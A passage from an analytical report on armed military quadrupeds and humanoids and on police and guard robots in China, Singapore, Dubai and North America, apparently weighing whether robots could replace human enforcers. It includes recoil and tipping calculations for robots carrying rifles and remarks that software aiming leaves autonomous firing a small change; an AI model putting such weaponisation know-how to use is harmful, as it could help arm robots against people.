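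Recoil is a bigger problem for light robots. An assault rifle fires a bullet of about 4 grams at about 900 m/s, so the bullet's momentum is about 3.6 kg·m/s. The gas behind the bullet adds roughly 50%, bringing the recoil to about 5.4 kg·m/s. If nothing held the robot in place, one shot would push a 50 kg quadruped backwards at 0.11 m/s and a 12 kg one at 0.45 m/s.

The kick also tips the robot, because the barrel is above its centre of mass. Suppose the barrel is 20 cm above it and the 50 kg robot has a moment of inertia (its resistance to turning) of 3 kg·m². One shot would make it rotate at

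0.2 × 5.4 / 3 = 0.36 radians per second,

or about 21 degrees per second. In a burst of ten rounds a second, the muzzle would rise about two degrees before the next shot, which would pass 3.6 metres over the target at 100 metres. Real robots do better than this because their legs push back, and a sprung mount can spread the kick over a longer time. Even so, in a video that spread online in July 2022, a small quadruped with a submachine gun on its back rocked violently as it fired. Single shots are much easier, since the robot can settle and aim again after each one.

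A humanoid has less margin. The same burst pushes back with an average force of 54 newtons. By the formula used earlier for pushing a door, an 80 kg humanoid that stands upright, with its centre of mass 10 cm in front of its heels, tips over backwards if the force at a shoulder height of 1.4 metres exceeds

80 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 1.4 ≈ 56 newtons.

A humanoid would have to lean forward or put one foot back when firing, as soldiers do. It also holds the gun in its hands, so a small error in any joint from the shoulder to the fingers moves the barrel.

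### Who fires

An operator who aims by hand must allow for the delay of the radio link. If the picture and the command together take 300 milliseconds, someone walking across the view at 1.4 m/s moves 42 cm before the gun fires, which is enough to make the shot miss. Engineers can avoid this by letting software aim. The operator selects a person on the screen, the software keeps the gun pointed at them, and the operator gives permission to fire.

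This improves accuracy, but it leaves the operator only to approve or refuse the decision to fire. Once the software can find, follow and aim at a person, only a small change to the program is needed to let it fire without permission. An army that has tested such a robot with an operator in the loop has therefore already built most of an autonomous one.

The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), which reprints a TIME article, says that current Pentagon protocols let automated systems attack only with a person's approval. The Pentagon's written directive doesn't require this. In the trials whose method of control is public, however, a person controlled the shot, so there was still a soldier who might refuse to fire, though further from the target.

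### Trials of armed quadrupeds

The American company Ghost Robotics showed a rifle mounted on its Vision 60 quadruped in a static display at a Washington arms fair in October 2021. SWORD Defense Systems, which made the rifle system, claimed a range of 1,200 metres but published no test from a walking robot.

In September 2023, US Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, strapped an M72 anti-tank rocket launcher to a small quadruped they called a robotic goat and fired the launcher remotely. The M72 suits a light robot because it has hardly any recoil. Its tube is open at both ends, so gas rushing out of the back balances the momentum of the rocket. The Marines presented the test as a way to keep the shooter at a safe distance. It showed that the idea works mechanically, but not how accurately the robot could shoot or how many rockets it could fire without help.

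The next American trials used the Vision 60, which weighs about 50 kg. The War Zone, a defence news site, reported in May 2024 that Marine special forces were evaluating two robots armed with rifles on turrets from Onyx Industries. The turret's software detects and tracks people, vehicles and drones, and a person decides whether to fire. The Marines said that carrying weapons was only one of the uses they were considering. In August 2024 the Army photographed an armed Vision 60 at Fort Drum, New York, during tests of ways to shoot down drones. A month later the Army took one to Saudi Arabia and said the robot engaged several static targets on the ground.

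China showed its own armed quadruped in May 2024 at Golden Dragon, an exercise with Cambodia. The robot weighed about 50 kg and had an automatic rifle on its back. Chinese state television showed a remote operator making it walk, hop and lie down, and soldiers following it into a building. A soldier in the film said it could replace a person in finding and striking an enemy in a city. When journalists attended, the handlers had the robots walk but not shoot, according to the news agency AFP.

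Later Chinese footage features a heavier machine of about 70 kg, which state media call a robot wolf. In July 2025 state television showed armed robot wolves training with infantry and small drones, and in September the army paraded them through Beijing. They also appeared that autumn in film of a beach landing exercise. The footage shows different units using the robots in different drills, which is decent evidence that Chinese units train with them. The broadcaster chooses the shots, so it is hard to judge from the footage how well the robots fight.

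| Date | Force and robot | Weapon | Control | Task | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | US Marines, small quadruped | M72 rocket launcher | Remote firing | Test of the concept | It fired; no accuracy figures |
| May 2024 (reported) | US Marine special forces, two Vision 60s | Rifles on turrets | Software tracks, a person fires | Evaluation for several uses | None |
| May 2024 | China, quadruped of about 50 kg | Automatic rifle | Remote operator | Leading soldiers into a building | Footage only |
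| August 2024 | US Army, Vision 60 | Rifle on a turret | Not published in detail | Shooting at drones | Photographs only |
| September 2024 | US Army, Vision 60 | Rifle on a turret with aiming software | Not published in detail | Shooting at static ground targets | It fired; no hit rate |
| July 2025 | China, robot wolves of about 70 kg | Automatic rifles | Not published in detail | Drill with infantry and drones | Footage only |
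| Autumn 2025 | China, robot wolves | Automatic rifles | Not published in detail | Beach landing drill | Footage only |

Some Chinese images of military robots are AI-generated. Reuters describes one montage, released by the Chinese army's Eastern Theatre Command in December 2025, in which quadrupeds and humanoids overwhelm Taiwan's defences.

A useful trial report would give the number of shots and hits at each distance, with the robot standing and walking, and how often it fell, lost its link or aimed at the wrong person. Armies may well have such figures and keep them secret. The robots may shoot well despite the lack of public data, since stabilised turrets have worked on tanks and ships for decades and a quadruped that stands still is a fairly steady platform. None of the trials required the robot to detain anyone, and shooting is probably the part of an enforcer's work that existing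 quadrupeds do best.

### Phantom in Ukraine

The best-known military humanoid is the Phantom MK-1, made by the San Francisco company Foundation. The company's own film shows its robot gingerly loading a mortar. Co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, wants the Phantom to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". A TIME reporter who visited in February 2026 saw it hold a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle, and a Phantom fell to the floor more than once during the visit.

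LeBlanc argues that a humanoid can use the grenade launchers, heavy machine guns and vehicles an army already owns, while other robots need purpose-built equipment. This argument is stronger for vehicles, which have seats, pedals and steering wheels, than for rifles, because a turret on a quadruped can hold a standard rifle and aim it more steadily than two robot hands. He also thinks humanoids could enter low bunkers that drones can't reach, and could confuse enemy sensors because they give off heat much like a person.

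Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026. According to The Independent (Uganda), they went initially to support reconnaissance at the front but mostly did logistics. Kravchenko, summarizing CNBC's reporting in the Ukrainian outlet Babel, says they delivered and retrieved cargo in dangerous areas, with US government support and in cooperation with Ukrainian officials. No account describes either robot firing a weapon there.

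Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the tests demonstrated the robots' potential for such work. He gave no number of trips, distances, falls or failures, so outsiders can't compare the Phantom with the machines Ukraine already uses. Militarnyi reports that the Phantom costs about $150,000, isn't waterproof, has too little battery life for large-scale use, and can carry only about 20 kg. Two of the ground robots that attacked the building in Kupiansk carried explosive charges at least ten times as heavy.

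Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* relays an even less flattering description from the BBC. The MK-1 that the BBC saw had no battery, couldn't get up after a fall, and had hands too weak and clumsy for demanding work, though it did resist pushes and move children's blocks. The robots in Ukraine must have had some source of power, so the BBC may have seen a different version. Being unable to get up is probably the worst of these faults for an enforcer, because anyone who knocked the robot down would disable it until a person came to lift it.

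RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* reports that the trial showed a robot in the field needs stronger joints, a longer running time and the ability to get up by itself. Foundation has since presented the MK-1's successor, the MK-2, which it says resists rain and dust and can carry 91 kg. That would be more than the MK-1's own mass of about 80 kg. The company also says the parts cost half as much and the new control system can learn an operation from as few as 60 human demonstrations.

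These are all the maker's claims, and there are no published field results for the MK-2. Foundation had planned to launch it in April 2026 and send it to Ukraine the same year, but now plans early production for the beginning of 2027. The company says a person should keep the final decision to use force, but doesn't rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. For now, its defence work is mainly logistics.

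Even that schedule looks doubtful, because Foundation has run out of money to pay its staff. IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* cites a CNBC report that employees were last paid on 15 October 2026 and then lost their health insurance, and that attendance at headquarters fell sharply. The company had been seeking a loan to cover wages since August.

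UA.News' *Foundation failed to pay salaries, CEO borrowed $4.6 million from company*, citing CNBC, says that Foundation's much-repeated figure of $24 million in US military research contracts refers to contracts held by Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought in late 2024. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* gives the example of an inherited Air Force award of about $1.8 million. The contracts are therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon examined the Phantom and liked it. They fund research, including on how a robot might place explosives on a door to help troops get in, and don't commit the military to buying any robots. The Next Web article also reports that General Motors denied claims in Foundation's marketing materials, and that LeBlanc said he was "embarrassed" the materials existed.

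### China's military humanoids

Chinese military interest in humanoids extends beyond any one company. In September 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents, official publications and company documents. Reuters found that Chinese military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements, trying to buy them, and studying how they might work with troops. It found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit.

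In the study closest to police work, described by TechSpot, six robots split between two assault teams help ground troops clear a building. Researchers at a National University of Defense Technology test centre in Xi'an published it in August 2025. The paper models a force that doesn't yet exist, so it didn't test whether real robots could open doors or climb over furniture. It also doesn't specify the robots' weapons, their rules for using force, or what they should do when they meet civilians. These omissions matter even more for a police force, since most of the people in an apartment block are civilians.

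The same university held a robot competition in June 2025 with tasks closer to routine enforcement work. In one event, robots had to slip into an area behind enemy lines, map it and find targets. Another was based on a scenario in which robots check identities, inspect discipline and patrol military bases. Bases would be a sensible place for an army to start using robots this way, because the people there have orders to cooperate and the army can arrange the buildings to suit the robots.

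The purchases are small. In May 2025 the army invited bids for one humanoid, including installation and training. Four months later, a notice with a university email address sought a system for humanoid perception and dexterous handling. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had supplied either. In June 2026 the army set aside about $300,000 for equipment to gather and label training data for humanoids, such as camera images, radar readings and records of which ground they can cross. That sum would buy two Phantoms. An army about to field humanoids would be spending far more, though a review of open documents can't rule out a secret programme.

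Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, already offers a full-size humanoid called Fuxi. Company documents from August 2026 describe it as capable of sentry duty, patrol, all-weather reconnaissance and dangerous work. Sentry duty and patrol are among the physically easier of the eight enforcement tasks. Norinco also sells a teleoperation system for Fuxi, so the robot would not have to decide everything for itself. But there seems to be no published test of how long Fuxi can stand guard, how far it can walk, or how it reacts when pushed.

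Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that humanoids still have problems with movement, perception and intelligence, and would have to become cheaper and easier to mass-produce before armies used them widely. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that humanoids could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, where hands and feet both help. She thought quadrupeds and wheeled or tracked robots would generally be cheaper and easier to use in large numbers for simpler scouting and supply work.

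### The US Army's competition

The best public test of military humanoids took place in Virginia in September 2026. The US Army had announced it a year earlier to find prototypes that could work alongside soldiers. Hepburn (2025), in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, reports that the Army offered up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million for later contracts. This is very little money for the arms industry and may have kept some of the strongest companies away.

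The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of whom demonstrated their technology at the Marine base at Quantico on 9 and 10 September. Two days of demonstrations can't measure reliability, but these took place outdoors, in front of evaluators with no reason to overrate the robots. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) lists checkpoint security, clearing obstacles and firefighting among the abilities officials considered.

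Only one of the five winners, Alex from IHMC Robotics in Florida, was a complete humanoid, although the rules had allowed prizes for two. Its motors are built to survive impacts, and it has some protection against bullets. According to figures from the robot's developer, reported by 24 Kanal, Alex weighs about 85 kg, can move at over 1.5 m/s, runs for more than two hours on a battery and can carry over 15 kg.

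At the event, Alex walked through a field in response to spoken commands. A person then steered it by remote control through woods and across gravel. It grasped a small shovel and began to dig, but failed to pour the dirt into a bucket. It then collapsed, and people took it away on a gurney. Walking over natural ground without a safety rope is an achievement. Alex's switch to remote control in the woods matches the Beijing obstacle race, where teams also trusted a human operator more on difficult ground.

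Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, told Military Times that the Army's requirements were beyond the state of the art. He said no robot can run at 28 miles per hour with a 50-pound load and operate for 24 hours. Tiangong Ultra averaged about 26 miles per hour in its record sprint, but it carried no load and ran for under nine seconds. Alex's stated speed is about an eighth of what the Army wants, and its stated running time is about a twelfth. A police robot wouldn't need to run that fast, because hardly anyone can, but it would need much of the endurance.

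The other four winners made parts or software, and their prizes suggest where the Army sees gaps. ACES Group offered energy storage, from large field units to batteries for single robots. Hydroplane offered a hydrogen fuel cell that it says has about three times the energy density of a diesel generator, though it didn't run a humanoid on the cell at the event. Ras Labs entered fingertip sensors that detect force, shape and slipping, which would help a robot hold a wrist without crushing it. Velocity Explorations entered software that turns orders and overheard radio traffic into robot actions.

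In *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*, an article by an Army writer, Kent says the military's humanoid group will next work on power and energy. This makes sense for an army in the field, which can't rely on having a charging point. Police robots have charging stations nearby, so they would gain more from better hands and fewer falls.

### The makers' pledge

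In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, not to help others do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They argued that putting weapons on robots that can go wherever people live and work would create new risks of harm and damage public trust. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

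The pledge has kept the signatories from openly selling armed robots, but their robots have still been fitted with weapons. The quadruped that carried the Marines' rocket launcher in 2023 looked like a Unitree Go1, and the robots at Golden Dragon in 2024 also appeared to be Unitree models. Unitree said it didn't sell to the Chinese military, which may be true, since anyone can buy its robots through a dealer and attach a gun later. The bolts, power socket and software access that let a university add a robotic arm or a camera also make it easy to add a turret.

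Besides promising not to arm its robots, a maker could ban weapons in its sales contracts, as Boston Dynamics does, and cut off updates and repairs to customers who break the ban. This would hinder a police force that needs spare parts, but an army could hire engineers to write its own software. The letter also asked lawmakers to help. Boston Dynamics backed a Massachusetts bill, introduced in 2023, to ban the arming of robots, but the bill exempted the military. None of these measures would stop a government that wanted armed robots, which is the case that matters most for a seizure of power.

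Civilian and military robot development overlapped before anyone armed the robots. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Unitree had based the designs of its best-selling quadrupeds on innovations paid for by the US military. Important makers were also missing from the pledge. Ghost Robotics, whose Vision 60 carried the rifles in most of the American trials, didn't sign. Foundation didn't exist until 2024, and LeBlanc says there is a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers.

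## Police and guard robots in service

Police forces and security companies use robots among the public in China, Singapore, Dubai and North America. These robots watch people, warn them and may deter some from breaking rules. When somebody ignores a warning, a human officer has to step in.

A robot watches when it films a street or reads a number plate, and warns when it tells someone to stop. It deters if people behave better because it is there. It compels only if it can overcome a person's refusal to comply by blocking, holding or injuring them. Most people obey a police officer without being touched, partly because they know the officer could use force. A robot that can only watch and warn depends on nearby officers for that threat.

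### Patrols in Chinese cities

In June 2025 the south-western city of Chengdu sent four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots to patrol its streets alongside human officers, according to Newsgd's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities*. By January 2026 a humanoid called R001 was directing traffic in Wuhu, in the east, wearing a police uniform and a white cap. R001 makes standard hand signals in time with the traffic lights, detects cyclists and pedestrians who break the rules, and plays them a spoken warning. It can also move to another post by itself on an officer's order.

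On 6 March 2026 a robot began working the morning rush hour from a platform in the middle of a junction in Bantian, a Shenzhen district of offices and technology companies. Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* describes it blowing a whistle and gesturing at e-bike riders without helmets. The local government said similar robots might later work at alcohol checkpoints, be the first to attend accidents and collect evidence of violations. Collecting evidence would be a real change because it could lead to fines. Pictures in Xinhua's *Humanoid robots deployed in wide range of applications in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) show a humanoid directing traffic in another part of the city in August. Robot street patrols were also among the attractions before an international summit in November, according to People's Daily Online's *Robots serve, patrol streets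 in S China's Shenzhen* (2026).

A robot police station in Bantian was in use by early July 2026, according to the *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily*'s *坂田机器人警务站正式投用* (2026). Posts about it spread around the world that September, and NDTV Profit reproduces one that presented it as a new launch. The station has humanoids, wheeled robots, quadrupeds, drones and driverless patrol cars. They patrol automatically, look for unusual behaviour, help search for missing people and let passers-by call for help by pressing a button. The station is a staffed control room attached to an ordinary police station, where commanders watch the robots' video on a large screen and send out orders.

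One of the humanoids on patrol is about 1.38 metres tall and weighs roughly 40 kg, according to NDTV Profit. It has half the mass of the 80 kg humanoid considered earlier, so its feet can resist only half the sideways force, about 235 newtons. A 70 kg adult leaning back can pull slightly harder than that and could drag it away, so the robot could hardly break up a fight, though it can report one.

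### The border crossing in Guangxi

In late 2025 UBTech won a $37 million government contract to supply its Walker S2 humanoid to the Fangchenggang border crossing between the Guangxi region and Vietnam. Under the plans reported in International Business Times UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public*, some robots would guide queues, direct vehicles and answer travellers' questions. Others would patrol corridors, look for blocked exits and alert officials if a crowd needed attention. Robots would also check container numbers and seals in the cargo lanes, and another group would inspect metal works.

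None of these tasks involves stopping a traveller. A border crossing also suits robots unusually well, because the floors are flat, armed officers are close by, and most people have a reason to cooperate because they want to get through. Nobody seems to have published results from the crossing, so the contract is evidence that a Chinese authority was willing to pay for humanoids at a border, but not of how useful they were there.

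### Hangzhou's traffic robots

Hangzhou provides the most detailed figures of any police deployment. Since May 2026 the local company SUPCON has placed 15 of its T2 robots at junctions there. The T2 is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kg and has two arms on a wheeled base. AsiaOne, which carries the Reuters report on the project, describes how it works. The robot uses cameras and radar to detect four kinds of violation:

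- riding an e-bike without a helmet
- carrying a passenger on an e-bike
- stopping a vehicle over the marked line
- crossing on foot against the signal

It then plays a polite warning. People can also ask it for directions or use it to contact the police.

From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. the robots move between set positions at their junctions without remote control, while traffic police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. The robots are autonomous, but their job is narrow. They don't have to choose where to patrol, follow a person around a corner or decide what to do about someone who refuses to obey, and they have no guns or power of arrest.

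SUPCON counted more than 170,000 warnings by 20 August. If all 15 robots worked every day from 1 May, that comes to

170,000 / (15 × 111 days × 11 hours) ≈ 9 warnings per robot per hour,

or one every six or seven minutes. That is plausible at a busy junction. A month later the city's traffic police gave a figure of over 230,000 violations, along with 11,000 occasions on which the robots had helped members of the public. LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) reports that the robots "dissuaded" people from these violations. Presumably the count includes riders who heard the warning and rode on.

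The company also says the robots helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing the stop line by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify either figure, and the traffic police did not answer its questions. Even if the fall is real, the robots may not have caused all of it. The police may have chosen the worst junctions, where violations would probably have fallen anyway, or fined more riders nearby. If violations fell by 40% at junctions with robots and by 25% at similar junctions without them, the robots would have reduced violations by 20%, from 75 to 60 for every original 100. The city could measure the robots' effect cheaply by assigning them to junctions at random and counting violations at junctions with and without robots.

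The claim that matters most for replacing enforcers is one from the police, that the robots reduced the pressure on officers at main junctions by 30–50% during peak hours. "Pressure" could mean fewer officers on the street or simply fewer tasks for the same officers. Even on the most generous reading, the numbers are small. If each robot did everything an officer does for 11 hours a day, the 15 would replace

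15 × 77 / 40 ≈ 29 full-time officers

in a city of more than 12 million people. SUPCON says nearly 50 such robots work in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year. At the same rate 200 robots would replace about 385 officers, in a country with roughly two million police.

Mistakes in this job also do very little harm. A robot that wrongly tells a cyclist to put on a helmet annoys her, but one that wrongly grabs her could injure her. Accuracy that is good enough for warnings may be far too low for anything more forceful.

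Humanoids have since joined the wheeled robots in Hangzhou for special events. According to Zhang, the humanoids that patrolled the city's marathon in November followed preset routes, and their maker described the job as repetitive roadside advice. Zhang also mentions the H2-X, a humanoid that Unitree unveiled in October. Unitree suggests it could shield a person from an attack, which would be a form of compulsion, but so far this is not a police duty.

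### Singapore and Dubai

Singapore's police have used autonomous patrol robots at Changi Airport's Terminal 4 since April 2023. Each has a camera on an extending mast, a siren, flashing lights and speakers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Operationalisation Of Patrol Robots At Changi Airport Terminal 4* (2023), the robots can "enforce a cordon or warn bystanders" until officers arrive. They mark the cordon with light and noise, but people can still walk past them. Police in the operations room can watch and talk to people through the robots.

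The force plans to put patrol robots in more terminals and some public transport hubs from 2027. The newer ones carry a defibrillator that the public can use. *Unmanned, but never without a human touch* (Tan, 2026) also describes the force's humanoid, CERA, which gives advice on preventing crime, tells stories and poses for photographs.

Singapore has more ambitious plans for humanoids and aims to have the first one working alongside officers by 2028. It opened a research centre for public-safety humanoids on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* puts the funding at about $100 million, presumably in Singapore dollars, and quotes the minister Edwin Tong as saying the aim is to support officers rather than replace them. Engineers can test robots and collect training data in the centre's mock-ups of a prison cell, part of a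 chemical plant and the scene of an explosion.

Two of the planned tasks are close to an enforcer's work. One remote-controlled robot would kneel in blast debris to look for evidence. Another would search prison cells for contraband, which is part of guarding detainees. CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches* notes that the necessary hands, fine control and sense of touch are still to be explored. Guards could move the prisoner out before the search, so the robot would not need to restrain anyone.

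Dubai has chosen a robotic police vehicle the size of a large car. The local company Micropolis began developing police robots in 2018. Its chief executive, Fareed Aljawhari, told Smart Cities Dive that the police had rejected an early model that resembled a delivery robot because they wanted "a real RoboCop". The company tested two larger models, the M1 and M2, in the city in 2025, without weapons. Aljawhari said the main aim was to make surveillance cheaper.

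In November 2026 the police showed an upgraded version, the DPR2. It drives itself, reads number plates, compares faces with a list of wanted people, and looks for knives, fights and thefts. Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* reports that when it detects one of these, it alerts the operations room and officers decide what to do. The DPR2 is mostly a moving camera, and it can't follow a suspect through a doorway. Aljawhari complained that Dubai was too safe to test the technology properly and hoped to take it to American cities.

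Headlines can make Dubai's robot force seem larger than it is. The 36 robots in Khaleej Times' *Dubai Police deploys 36 robots, plans to expand AI use further* (2026) are software programs that do repetitive office work on computers.

### Knightscope and the American guard robots

American customers have been trying security robots for over a decade. Reporters at the non-profit outlet Proof News found 21 deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. They published the count with 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Most of the cancelled contracts were with Knightscope, a Californian company whose best-known model, the K5, is a tall cone on wheels that patrols by itself and streams video.

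In September 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, introduced a K5 robot at the Times Square subway station for the overnight shift. He said it cost $9 an hour, less than the minimum wage. But it couldn't climb stairs, and police officers escorted it for at least part of the trial. The city let the trial expire in 2024, and the robot reportedly ended up in an empty shop. City officials did not answer Proof News' questions about why.

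Dublin, Ohio, stopped a planned two-year robot trial in May 2026, after less than ten months. The city said the robot had not fully met operational needs. The robot had led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases, as Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* also reports. That alone doesn't prove failure, since a robot that deterred every offender would have the same record.

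At San Antonio's airport in 2024, a Knightscope robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way, and did not respond efficiently to door alarms. After a month, the airport decided against leasing it for a year for $21,000. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 guards. American guards earn about $40,000 a year on average, so they would cost about $168,000, eight times as much as the lease. A robot that did even a quarter of their work would have saved the airport money, so its refusal is good evidence that the robot was of little use there.

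Deterrence without force may also wear off as people get used to it. In Tempe, Arizona, a robot from another company, Daxbot, used to order people off a private campus. Adam Pioth, a frequent visitor, filmed the robot being outwitted, and the video was shown on television. Later, he said, the robots only slowed down to look at him, and then they disappeared. Hangzhou's cyclists may also stop obeying the robot there once they learn that it can't fine them, unless a police officer sometimes does.

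Daxbot's trial in Salem, Oregon, went better. Three robots patrolled a car park for three months, and complaints dropped sharply. The police couldn't tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming measures were responsible, and the city found no money to continue. Knightscope has now bought a company that supplies human guards. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, says neither technology nor people can do everything, but the combination can be powerful.

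### Spot in sieges and chemical spills

More than 60 bomb squads and armed response teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, according to company figures cited in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025). They send it to inspect chemical spills or find out whether a suspect is armed. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two Spots, including accessories.

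The most forceful use Kelly describes was in Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024. A man had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The operator, John Ragosa, sent Spot to corner him, and officers then used tear gas and made the arrest themselves. Ragosa said the man was stunned and seemed to wonder what the machine was. The robot gave the officers information and time. Surprise may have helped too, but it may help less if the next suspect has seen a robot dog before.

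New York's police returned a leased Spot robot in 2021 after public protests over cost and surveillance, but later bought two. Their current rules, in NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), require a trained operator at the scene to control the robot continuously. The rules prohibit surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control, and immobilising a vehicle or suspect. The robots may not carry weapons or use face recognition. This excludes almost all enforcement work, including the traffic work that Chinese robots already do.

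The US immigration agency, ICE, plans to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robot dogs and accessories, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας* (2026). At the article's price of about $75,000 each, $2 million would buy at most 26 robots. The agency wants remote-controlled robots to inspect dangerous or cramped places before its officers go in. This could make raids safer for the officers, and therefore easier to order, but officers would still have to detain people themselves.

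### Killing by robot

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police killed him by detonating about half a kilogram of explosive carried in by a bomb-disposal robot. It was the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

The robot in Dallas was an ordinary remote-controlled machine that made no decisions. It didn't need to recognise the man, aim at him or get back out. The case supports the view that killing is much easier for a robot than arresting, since police killed him a decade ago with a machine that could not have handcuffed anyone.

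In late November 2022, San Francisco's governing board voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but wanted the option of using explosives. After protests, the board reversed the decision a week later.

Supporters of such robots argue that they save officers' lives and that a remote operator can safely wait. Opponents reply that police who face no danger may use deadly force sooner, and that a robot able to deliver explosives could often deliver tear gas or a telephone instead. The Dallas case can't settle this argument because nobody knows what the officers, who had already negotiated for hours, would have done without the robot.

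Smart Cities Dive reported in 2025 that the United States had no general ban on arming robots. Massachusetts, New York and California had considered bills to restrict the practice, but New York's would have exempted the police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024 because he thought it would block beneficial uses by law enforcement.

### The deployments compared

| Place | Machine | Number | Task | Autonomy | Legal power | Independent evidence |
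|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu | Quadrupeds, wheeled robots, humanoids | Not known | Patrol with officers | Not known | None reported | None found |
| Wuhu | R001 humanoid | 1 | Traffic signals and warnings | Detects and warns by itself; moves on command | None reported | None found |
| Bantian, Shenzhen | Humanoids, quadrupeds, wheeled robots, vehicles, drones | Not known | Patrol, alarms, searches for missing people | Automatic patrol; commanders watch and give orders | None reported | None found |
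| Guangxi border | Walker S2 humanoid | Not known | Queues, corridors, cargo checks | Not known | None announced | None found |
| Hangzhou | SUPCON T2, wheeled | 15 | Traffic warnings | Autonomous for 11 hours a day between set positions | No power of arrest | Reuters could not verify the results |
| Changi Airport, Singapore | Wheeled patrol robots | Not known | Visible patrol, temporary cordons | Autonomous patrol; officers talk through it | None reported | None found |
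| Dubai | DPR2 driverless vehicle | Not known | Recognising faces, plates and fights | Drives itself; officers respond | None reported | None found |
| New York, Dublin (Ohio), San Antonio | Knightscope K5 | 1 at each site | Patrol and video | Patrols by itself | None | Customers ended or declined to extend all three trials |
| United States and Canada | Spot quadruped | Over 60 police units | Sieges, bombs, chemical spills | Walks by itself; an operator decides | None of its own; officers use theirs | Accounts of single cases, no success rate |
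| Dallas, 2016 | Bomb-disposal robot | 1 | Killing a gunman | Remote control | None of its own; officers used theirs | Police and court records |

Robots' lack of legal power is a weaker safeguard than it may look. The robot used in Dallas needed no legal authority of its own, because the officers using it were already allowed to kill in those circumstances. An operator could likewise make an arrest through a robot that was physically capable of one. A ruler could also grant robots new legal powers much faster than he could equip them with working hands.

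### Publicity or an early stage

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that security robots are "security theater, more optics than results". They show the public that somebody is doing something about crime. Much of the evidence fits this view. Xinhua's *走进深圳龙岗机器人街区* (2026) shows that Bantian's police robots patrol a district with a robot theatre, a showroom and a test site, where robots dance and play in a band. Singapore's humanoid poses for photographs. Most American programmes ended after the novelty wore off.

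The alternative view is that police are using an immature technology in easy jobs to improve it. Zhang Guibing, whose company AiMOGA makes R001, says that robots improve quickly only if they collect data in real use. Hangzhou offers some support for this view, since its first robots could monitor only one direction at a junction, and by September the police had upgraded them to turn towards the traffic as needed. Shenzhen's plans for checkpoints and evidence, and Singapore's mock cells, also suggest that some governments want robots to do more over time. Ivan Sun, a criminologist at the University of Delaware, expects police robots to use force and chase suspects, but not to replace officers completely, according to The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028*.

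Both readings can be true, since a robot that attracts a crowd with cameras can also collect data. The data from these jobs mostly cover traffic, faces and pavements, so they should help robots move and recognise people. None of the robots touches anybody, so these jobs won't supply the missing data on arrests.

Public acceptance of current police robots may not carry over to robots that use force. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, worries that calling Spot a dog makes people fond of a piece of police equipment. Her concern is reasonable for surveillance, which people may stop noticing. But someone who has taken a selfie with a traffic robot could still object strongly when a robot grabs a neighbour.

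Patrol robots in the United States seem to have been used mainly for publicity, since most customers who paid for them gave them up. Bomb squads are an exception. They keep buying Spot for useful work, though officers still make the arrests. The evidence from China doesn't yet support a confident judgement, because the figures come from companies and police forces with an interest in success, and state media report few failures.

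Robots that do routine work could still help a ruler if they free human officers for other tasks. If Hangzhou's robots really do take over up to half the work at its main junctions at rush hour, the city could send some of those traffic officers to a demonstration instead.

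## China's drive to mass-produce humanoids

Few of the humanoids that China makes go to the police. Most perform, greet visitors, or repeat simple movements in state-funded centres where engineers record them. But a country that builds tens of thousands of humanoids a year could build them for a police force, if somebody designed one that could do the work. Chinese output is growing so fast that supply may soon stop being the main obstacle to police use.

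### Plans, funds and purchases

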